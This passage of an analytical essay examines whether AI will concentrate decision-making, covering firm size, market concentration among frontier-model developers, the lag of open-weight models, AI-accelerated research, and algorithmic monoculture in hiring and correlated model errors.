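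There may be a limit to how large teams can get. Farach, an economist at Microsoft, models a manager who spends time on each subordinate. AI can reduce only part of that time, because some consequential decisions still need a person. If each subordinate takes 10 percent of the manager's time, a team can have ten people. If 2 of those 10 percentage points go to decisions that need a person, even perfect AI can't raise the limit above 50. If no decisions need a person, there is no limit. Farach assumes the minimum time per subordinate and doesn't measure it, and it may depend on rules as well as on AI's ability. An employer that accepts nominal approval can reduce it to a few seconds per decision.

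The most direct evidence on autonomy is the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90 percent of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. Among managers using the tools, 60 percent thought their decisions had improved. The OECD attributes this partly to managers having more autonomy to decide, whereas Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts that managers like these should lose autonomy.

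That is limited evidence against the prediction. The tools range from simple scheduling programs to AI, and managers were judging their own freedom. A manager can gain autonomy while the workers below lose it, for example when software starts assigning tasks that workers used to divide among themselves. And 28 percent of the managers reported that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, which suggests that they may not have been confident that the decisions were theirs.

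### Bigger firms or smaller ones

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also predict larger firms, but recent studies disagree on this. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared startups built around AI with others founded in the same industry and period. The AI startups had 25 percent fewer employees, and the share of managers among their staff was roughly 15 percent lower. Their valuations were similar, so each employee accounted for about a third more value. A company can therefore employ fewer people without losing economic value, and fewer people then share its decisions.

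In a study of 21,559 US firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs, those that adopted AI intensively increased their staff by about 10.2 percent over the following two years, according to a summary by NetChoice, a technology industry group. Firms that spent trivial amounts on AI showed no measurable change. This fits the prediction better, but firms that expect to grow may also spend the most on AI.

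It may be too early to see much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to show that 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026. Only 2 percent reported that AI had reduced their staff. Weighted by employment, the adoption figure rises to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. If that lead lasts, it would favour the companies that already have the most decisions to centralise.

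### What would keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why even very capable AI might leave some decisions with local staff. Some knowledge is hard to codify. People can read a customer's face or tone of voice, and they often handle rare cases better than AI because there is little data to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves. But mistakes in rare cases often do the most harm, so people could keep a small share of decisions and still decide much of what matters. They would need to stay in practice, which is harder when they no longer handle routine cases.

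Another reason for caution is that, in the model, managers who no longer decide anything have less incentive to find out what their neighbourhood wants. Headquarters may acquire what they know today and then find, a few years later, that nobody has been learning anything new. Hayek stressed that useful local knowledge changes daily. A copy of it would therefore soon go out of date unless cameras, sales data or customers kept it current.

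Some decisions can't wait for a signal to reach the centre and return. Trading systems and military drones may have only milliseconds to act, and a rover on Mars has to act alone because a message from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Contracts and instructions, even those between machines, also can't cover every situation in advance, so local agents may need the right to act when something unforeseen happens.

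These two reasons keep decisions local, but they don't ensure that humans make them. If 1,000 drones choose their own targets and all run the same model, the decisions are made in 1,000 places, but the effective number of decision-makers is close to one. Only differences in the drones' instructions or observations would raise that number.

People may also insist on a human decision-maker, such as a judge for sentencing or a pilot for landing, whatever it costs. The law often supports them by requiring professional licences or human oversight. Privacy law can stop a company from pooling the data that central control needs, and merger control can stop it from growing by acquisition. Unlike the limits of AI, these obstacles won't necessarily weaken as the technology improves, though a legislature can remove the legal ones.

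### Expertise for everyone

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could just as easily move decisions away from headquarters. He points out that much of the knowledge that is hard to write down is already at headquarters. In a franchise, the local routines are in a manual, while head office has the skill in marketing and managing suppliers. If AI makes that skill cheap, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

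Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local staff, but argue that headquarters keeps its advantage where the coordination gain is large and local autonomy is low. If Goldfarb is right, AI would raise local autonomy. In the example with 20 cafés, raising local autonomy (α) from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the threshold from about 1.2 to about 1.9, even if headquarters can process every café. With λ at 1.5, the condition fails at every level of processing capacity once α passes about 0.45. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI increases headquarters' capacity more than it increases managers' ability to work without headquarters, and nobody has measured either effect.

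Coordination might not require a common owner either. Goldfarb cites Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which provide payments and logistics to millions of small sellers who still choose what to sell. Access to AI has also spread faster than access to computers or the internet did. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI.

Some evidence of this comes from the formation of new companies. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares startups whose work was more and less exposed to generative AI, using data on 94,789 US startups. After the release of ChatGPT, startups with fully exposed work cut employment by 8 percent, mostly among junior staff. But in the more exposed markets, the number of startups formed rose by 6 percent and their average size fell by 4 percent, leaving total employment almost unchanged.

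A 6 percent rise disperses decisions only slightly, and it may not reach many kinds of people. Founders who could program made the largest staff cuts in Gupta and colleagues' data. The AI startups that Kim and Koning studied were more likely than other startups to hire senior, elite-educated people, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. The junior employees who lost their jobs had made many small decisions, though few of the large ones.

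Those who expect AI to concentrate decisions and those who expect it to spread them both cite Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee. If that company replaces one with 1,000 staff, its founder alone makes the decisions those staff used to share. If the 1,000 former employees each start a company, more people end up running a company. But they would be less independent than their number suggests if they all took the same advice from the same few AI suppliers, or sold through a marketplace that could change its terms overnight.

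## Why a few companies supply the deciding models

Founders who run their companies on rented AI may have few suppliers to choose from. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but can't download. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from a larger group of developers. The cost of building a frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given time, largely explains why so few companies sell one, but it is much less useful for predicting whether one company will move well ahead of the others.

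### Large fixed costs and cheap copies

Suppose a company spends $4 billion developing a model and then 50 cents on computing power for each task. Its average cost per task is $4 billion divided by the number of tasks, plus 50 cents. That is $4.50 at one billion tasks and 70 cents at 20 billion. A newcomer with an equally good model and the same costs, but a twentieth of the tasks, would have to charge more than six times as much to break even.

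The same arithmetic limits how many developers a market can support. If customers pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, at most four developers can break even. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) showed that when companies can improve quality through fixed spending, a larger market may lead them to spend more instead of attracting new competitors. If the $40 billion grows to $80 billion and the race for quality doubles the cost of staying at the frontier, the market can still support at most four developers.

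Training runs have become larger. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about a 24-fold increase in 28 months, though Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative.

Extra copies of a model are cheap only while there are chips to run them on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, and new factories take years to build. A chip shortage protects developers who have secured chips, but it also limits how much of the market any of them can serve. If the leader has enough chips for 30 percent of the world's demand, the other 70 percent has to go elsewhere, however good the leader's model is. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested in May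 2026 that computing prices might be rising, as they would if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing.

The companies that own the chips may not be the ones that build the best models. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both sell models that compete with Claude. A supplier like this could raise its prices or keep the chips for itself, so it has some power over decisions made with a model it didn't build.

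### Learning from use

Developers also use feedback from customers to improve their models. When a programmer rejects an agent's proposed change, the agent's developer can train the next model on that feedback, and a better model attracts more programmers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* describes training on live user feedback as part of the first clear technical area where closed developers could dominate. Developers of open-weight models are at a disadvantage because other companies run many of the copies and keep the feedback.

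The largest AI services can each learn from about a billion users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). Weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable, so growth rates are more informative. Gemini's users grew by 54 percent in a year. OpenAI's grew by less than 50 percent, since ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, as Tech.eu reported in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. If learning from use gave the larger service a growing advantage, OpenAI should have grown faster than Gemini. Its slower growth is only weak evidence against such an advantage, because Google can promote Gemini through its search engine and on Android phones.

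Extra feedback also brings diminishing returns. The error in an estimate from random samples shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times the feedback only halves the error. Extra feedback helps most with rare problems. A problem that occurs once in 10 million conversations comes up about 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations, but about once a day in a service with 10 million.

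The number of people who use a company's models is a poor guide to how many consequential decisions those models make. A few hundred insurers and hospitals may delegate more of these decisions to AI than a billion people asking about recipes and homework.

### What a small lead in quality is worth

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). If an attempt costs $10 with Opus and $1 with Ergo, Ergo saves $9 a task but fails 20 percentage points more often, so it is the better choice only if a failure costs less than $9 / 0.20, or $45. Making Ergo free would raise that limit only to $50. A company that needs a minor script might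 take the cheaper model, but a hospital deciding how to treat a patient should pay for the better one.

A customer who can check results automatically could instead run Ergo twice for $2. At least one attempt would succeed 88 percent of the time if failures were independent, but they probably aren't, because a task that is too hard the first time is usually too hard the second time. Few consequential decisions come with an automatic check, and a judge, for example, can't try two sentences on the same defendant and keep the one that works.

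Small differences in reliability also grow over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 13 percent. Agents that correct their own mistakes do better, but the more reliable agent still has an advantage.

Cheap models could therefore do most of the tasks while the best model makes most of the decisions that matter. If 95 of every 100 tasks have $20 at stake each and go to cheap models, and the other five have $100,000 at stake each and go to the best model, the best model does 5 percent of the tasks but handles more than 99 percent of the money at stake. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained the incomes of star performers in a similar way. He argued that several mediocre performances don't add up to an excellent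 one, and that a recording lets one performer reach a very large audience.

Interconnects expects a division of this kind, with open models taking more of the repetitive work in business software. Many customers still pay for the most intelligent model, and the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This leaves open models "in a state of perpetual catch-up", as Interconnects puts it.

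But a small lead wins customers only if they notice it. A hospital would need to test two models on about 5,300 cases each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 97 and 96 percent accuracy. Many buyers will never run such a test and will instead choose a supplier they already have a contract with. This also favours a few large companies, but not necessarily the one with the best model.

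### How far behind open-weight models are

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and Ergo scored 323. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converted those scores into time by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By this method, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

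Other analyses use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight with private questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

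| Analysis | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, best open model, December 3 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
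| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the best guide to how well a model will handle a company's own problems, because developers can't train for questions they have never seen. The true lag for many customers may therefore be closer to nine months than three.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But in the benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Raschka's figures for the lag at launch have no obvious trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

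How much a lag matters depends on the decision. An insurer that takes a year to approve new software would hardly notice being four months behind, but a bank whose attackers have a better model than its defenders might notice within a day.

### How a lead could grow

The same lead in months is a larger lead in ability when progress is faster. If ability doubles every T months, a developer that is L months ahead leads by a factor of 2^(L/T). A six-month lead is a factor of 1.4 if ability doubles every year, and a factor of 4 if it doubles every three months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every 3.5 months, which would make a six-month lead a factor of 3.3. A rival that stays six months behind therefore falls further behind in ability whenever progress speeds up.

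The speed-up that worries people most would come from AI that does AI research, because a developer could use its best model to build a better one, then use that one to build the next. This feedback loop doesn't by itself increase the number of months by which the leading developer is ahead. Suppose the pace of progress depends only on how good a developer's own models are. A rival that reaches the leader's present level in six months will then progress as fast as the leader does now, and it will pass every later milestone six months after the leader. The lead grows only if the rival progresses more slowly at the same level, for example because it has fewer chips, and it shrinks if the rival can copy the leader's methods.

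Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a team spends half its time thinking and programming, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, that half shrinks to 5 percent of the original time. The experiments still take 50 percent, so the project takes 55 percent as long and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking and programming could only double the speed. Research could speed up more if AI also picked better experiments. If the team then needed 2.3 times less computing power for each result, it would finish in 27 percent of the original time, or 3.7 times as fast.

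In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI systems choose experiments well. They wrote eight open-ended tasks resembling the work of leading AI developers and recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. Each run ended after 40 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours in total. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with 2.3 times less computing power, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

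The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The two results are compatible. Suppose an expert scores 50 after 10 hours of computing, 55 after 20 and 60 after 40, and a model scores five points higher at each stage. The model reaches 60 in half the time, so it counts as twice as efficient, although its final score of 65 is only 8 percent higher. The efficiency figure is the right one for estimating how much research a limited supply of chips can support, but it can make a modest improvement in the research look large.

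TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether the model could have chosen a good one. On a separate benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred in 60 percent of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Guessing would score 50 percent, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than chance. People at AI companies may keep choosing the research questions for a while after they stop designing the experiments, much as Claude Code's users decide what to build.

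### OpenAI's faster progress in 2026

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's own training records. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives figures on how well the company's models predict text they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

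GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37 percent (a score of about 0.99), and GPT-4 gave it 40 percent (about 0.91), according to the summary of OpenAI's figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at 47 percent (about 0.76) began producing major results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 50 percent (between 0.68 and 0.70).

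*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

AI doing research might explain the change, but so might more ordinary causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. This fits the pattern Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If gw is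 right, the rapid improvement was a delayed catch-up and may not last. Part of it may also come from the measurement, because OpenAI used a small set of text and changed how its models divide text into pieces.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that log-perplexity also misses the later training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. A company could therefore be well ahead on one measure and behind on the other.

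The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's pace on Epoch's index roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI were already speeding up its own development, the first company to accelerate should have kept accelerating, but Anthropic caught up with OpenAI instead. Both companies may have adopted the same method of training models to reason, at different times. Todd judged in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgment may be out of date.

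### Models that only their developers can use

These gaps are all between publicly available models. OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from an unreleased model, and on November 30 Anthropic published findings on cryptography by an internal version of Claude (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026). If a developer has a model three months before releasing it, a rival that is three months behind the developer's public models is six months behind its internal one.

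Outsiders know little about how large this hidden lead is. METR plotted the scores of several unreleased Anthropic models, and dprkay (2026) noted in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of them were within about 1.7 points of public models with the same dates. At the trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. OpenAI's published chart includes an internal model with a larger advantage over GPT-6.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders saw these figures because the companies allowed it. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, it had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

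An AI model can add to the concentration of decisions even if its developer never releases it. The developer can use it to choose experiments, write software and plan strategy while everyone else relies on older models. Safety rules that delay a release can lengthen this lead unless they also restrict internal use.

### Imitators, prices and changes of leader

Competitors have usually imitated leading models quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, open models took until July 2024 to match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023. DeepSeek V3 then nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

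Imitators also seem to need much less computing power than the companies they follow. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored five months earlier. Epoch tentatively estimates that GPT-5's training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 11 times as many. Improving algorithms may be one reason for the difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a company that starts a year after the leader would need 25 to 35 percent as much.

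These savings make it cheaper for a rival to match the leader's earlier models. But the leader can use the same savings to train a better model, so overtaking it may not become any easier.

Some improvements are also harder to copy than others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of data and methods from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. All the data in their experiment was public, so any developer could have used it. A company that trains its models mostly on private conversations or on examples it has paid experts to write has an advantage, because rivals can't download that data. But the experiment used less than a millionth of the computing power that Epoch estimates for GPT-5, and the relative gains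 from data and model design may be different at full scale.

Competition keeps prices down even where there are few sellers. Google's Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). In September, Mozilla found that the best open model on another Artificial Analysis index trailed the leading closed model by three points at 60 percent of the price. Low prices leave developers less money to cover their fixed costs, and those that can't cover them will eventually drop out, so a price war could end with fewer suppliers.

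The lead on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models and on Artificial Analysis's main index has changed often, but only among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On Epoch AI's list, it passed from Google to OpenAI in April 2025, back to Google in November and back to OpenAI in December. On Artificial Analysis's index, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October 2026, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 replaced it within two weeks. A customer who switched to the best model each time would have used several suppliers, all of them among these three companies.

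Open weights offer a different kind of protection, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer raises prices, changes its policies or closes. The developer therefore no longer has real authority over how the model decides. This protection depends on developers continuing to publish weights. In November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba, which had long released open models, launched Qwen4-Max without its weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026). None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so users can run these models but can't rebuild them.

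### One company, a few companies, or two countries

The evidence that one company will supply most consequential decisions is weak. Even with a single rival, the leader would need 79 percent of decisions, weighted by their stakes, to bring the effective number of deciders down to 1.5. It would have to stay so far ahead that customers would accept no other model, and own or rent enough chips to serve them all. Leads among the top companies have lasted weeks or months, and when chips are scarce, customers turn to whichever company has capacity. AI-driven research could change this if ability started doubling every month or two and one developer had far more chips than the others. That developer might also gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling it, and its lead would then not show up in market shares.

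There is much stronger support for concentration in a handful of companies. In September 2026, the top four models on the index that Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open. For high-stakes work, where a small gain in quality outweighs almost any difference in price, most customers will probably choose among the few companies at the top. For routine decisions, customers already have many alternatives, and a six-month-old model is often good enough. Rival companies' models can also resemble one another, which would leave fewer independent deciders than companies.

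The case for concentration is strongest at the level of countries. The companies that have traded the lead are all American, and China has the best open-weight model, about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure. Other countries can still build their own. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Such a model might be good enough for ordinary administration, but a government that wanted the best model for a decision about war or a financial crisis would have to rent an American one, or download a Chinese one that lags behind it. There are still more than two deciders as long as the companies in each country compete and set their own policies. The number would fall to two only if each government could tell its developers how their models should decide.

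## When many deciders rely on similar models

Decisions can become concentrated when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, even if no company dominates the market and no institution gives up its right to decide. This is called algorithmic monoculture. For example, 10,000 loan officers might each keep the final say but all consult the same model.

Suppose ten firms each wrongly reject a good candidate with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, all ten reject the candidate with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 times in a million. If all ten follow the same model, they make the same decision, so all ten reject the candidate 30 percent of the time. No firm has become less accurate, so none would see anything wrong in its own records.

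### One vendor and 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern at pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model then recommended them or didn't. The data cover about 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models turned down 42 percent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

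Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42 percent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Among people who applied to ten, 4 percent got none, compared with about 2 in 10,000 by the same rough calculation. After accounting for some positions being stricter than others, Bommasani and colleagues still found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

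They also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation of people applying to a realistic range of jobs, each person had to submit 25 applications before the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1 percent. Ten would have been enough if the models had decided independently.

These shared rejections aren't necessarily all mistakes, since some applicants may suit fewer jobs, and the study didn't measure how well the rejected people would have worked. The models also used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at every employer using its models during that time.

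For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms. The pattern of rejections was consistent with firms deciding independently. But the experimenters had designed the fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, so the firms had little to agree about. When human recruiters judge real people, their rejections are probably somewhat correlated too.

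### Who is left without a job

When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model doesn't leave more people unemployed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that a firm that loses its first choice to a rival hires the next person on the list. The ten-firm example ignores this by treating every firm as free to hire anyone it likes. The example fits loans better, since a bank that finds more good borrowers can often lend more.

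Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model changes who is left without a job, because the same applicants rank at the bottom everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human errors overlap too, because hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove.

The pymetrics records show that racial disparities in a hiring model's recommendations can take some work to find. Overall, the models recommended Black applicants at 90 percent of the rate for white applicants, which passes the 80 percent threshold that US regulators use. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants. They could run this check only because pymetrics gave them its data.

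### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Monoculture can also reduce the quality of decisions overall, even if the shared model is more accurate than anything it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can happen when two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each uses either its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both.

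Suppose two firms are choosing among three candidates, a star and two equally mediocre ones. Each firm's recruiters rank the star first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent, and the two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently. The algorithm ranks the star first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the star 60 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent of cases, the second firm hires the star if its recruiters ranked the star first or just behind the person already hired, which happens 70 percent of the time. One of the firms therefore hires the star 60 + 0.4 × 70, or 88 percent of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they work down the same list, so one of them hires the star only when the algorithm ranks the star in the top two, which happens 85 percent of the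 time.

Neither firm can escape this by going back to its recruiters. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the star, averaged over going first and going second:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 42.5 percent instead of 44.

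Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on that list. A fresh opinion is then worth having for the firm that hires second.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

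If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it would rather keep its own recruiters, by the first condition. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm expects the same quality of hire from either. With recruiters, that expected quality depends on how well the firm does when it hires first and when it hires second, behind a rival with the algorithm. If both firms used recruiters, each would do just as well when hiring first and better when hiring second, by the second condition. Both would therefore be better off than if they both used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, although the total expected quality of their hires is still lower than if both used recruiters.

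The proof assumes that recruiters at different firms make independent errors, that both firms value the same candidates equally, and that candidates accept any offer. Its conditions on ranking errors always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of such errors. For errors that follow a bell curve, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved these conditions only for three candidates. In another common model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking has no effect.

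The losses are also small in their examples. In one, sharing the algorithm reduces the total value of the people hired by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

The paradox disappears when the capability gap is wide. In the example with the star, it appears only if the algorithm ranks the star first about 67 to 76 percent of the time (with its mistakes split evenly between second and third place). Below that range, at least one firm would keep its recruiters, and above it, two firms sharing the algorithm do better than two with independent recruiters. This argument against monoculture therefore weakens as AI improves. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

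Hedden and Raghavan go further and argue that a shared ranking can be better than independent ones. In their simulations, firms made the best hires when they all used a single score that averaged their independent assessments. Someone would have to keep producing those assessments, which firms might stop paying for. The decisions would also be just as concentrated, though more accurate, since every firm would still use the same ranking.

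### Whether rival models make the same mistakes

Even if customers use models from several AI companies, those models might make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. One Google model and one from the company Writer shared nearly all their wrong answers, although nobody had announced any link between them.

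Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Customers who want the best model for a high-stakes decision would therefore choose among the models whose errors overlap most.

The team also simulated hiring with 20 models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model scored highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would get none, because all the firms would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore prevented most of these exclusions, and some of the 20 percent who were still excluded may have been unsuited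 to the job.

In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model, because the people it ranked highly could choose among many offers.

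Shared mistakes also make it less useful to have one model check another, because a model that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. An insurer that had a second AI system review the first one's refusals might catch far fewer mistakes than it expected.

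Some of this agreement may arise simply because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, just as two people who have never met might fall for the same trick question. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards, allowing for how hard each question and answer was. Almost all the excess agreement disappeared on the leaderboard with the 60 percent figure. Some remained on the other, where it seemed to cluster by model family and developer.

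But they had to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared blind spot just looks hard. This makes monoculture hardest to detect where it is strongest. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity showed up only after the researchers added models from other companies.

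The reason every model misread a résumé makes no difference to the rejected applicant, but it matters when comparing models with human recruiters. If the recruiters would have misread it too, the applicant would not have had ten independent chances with them either.

### Counting deciders whose errors are correlated

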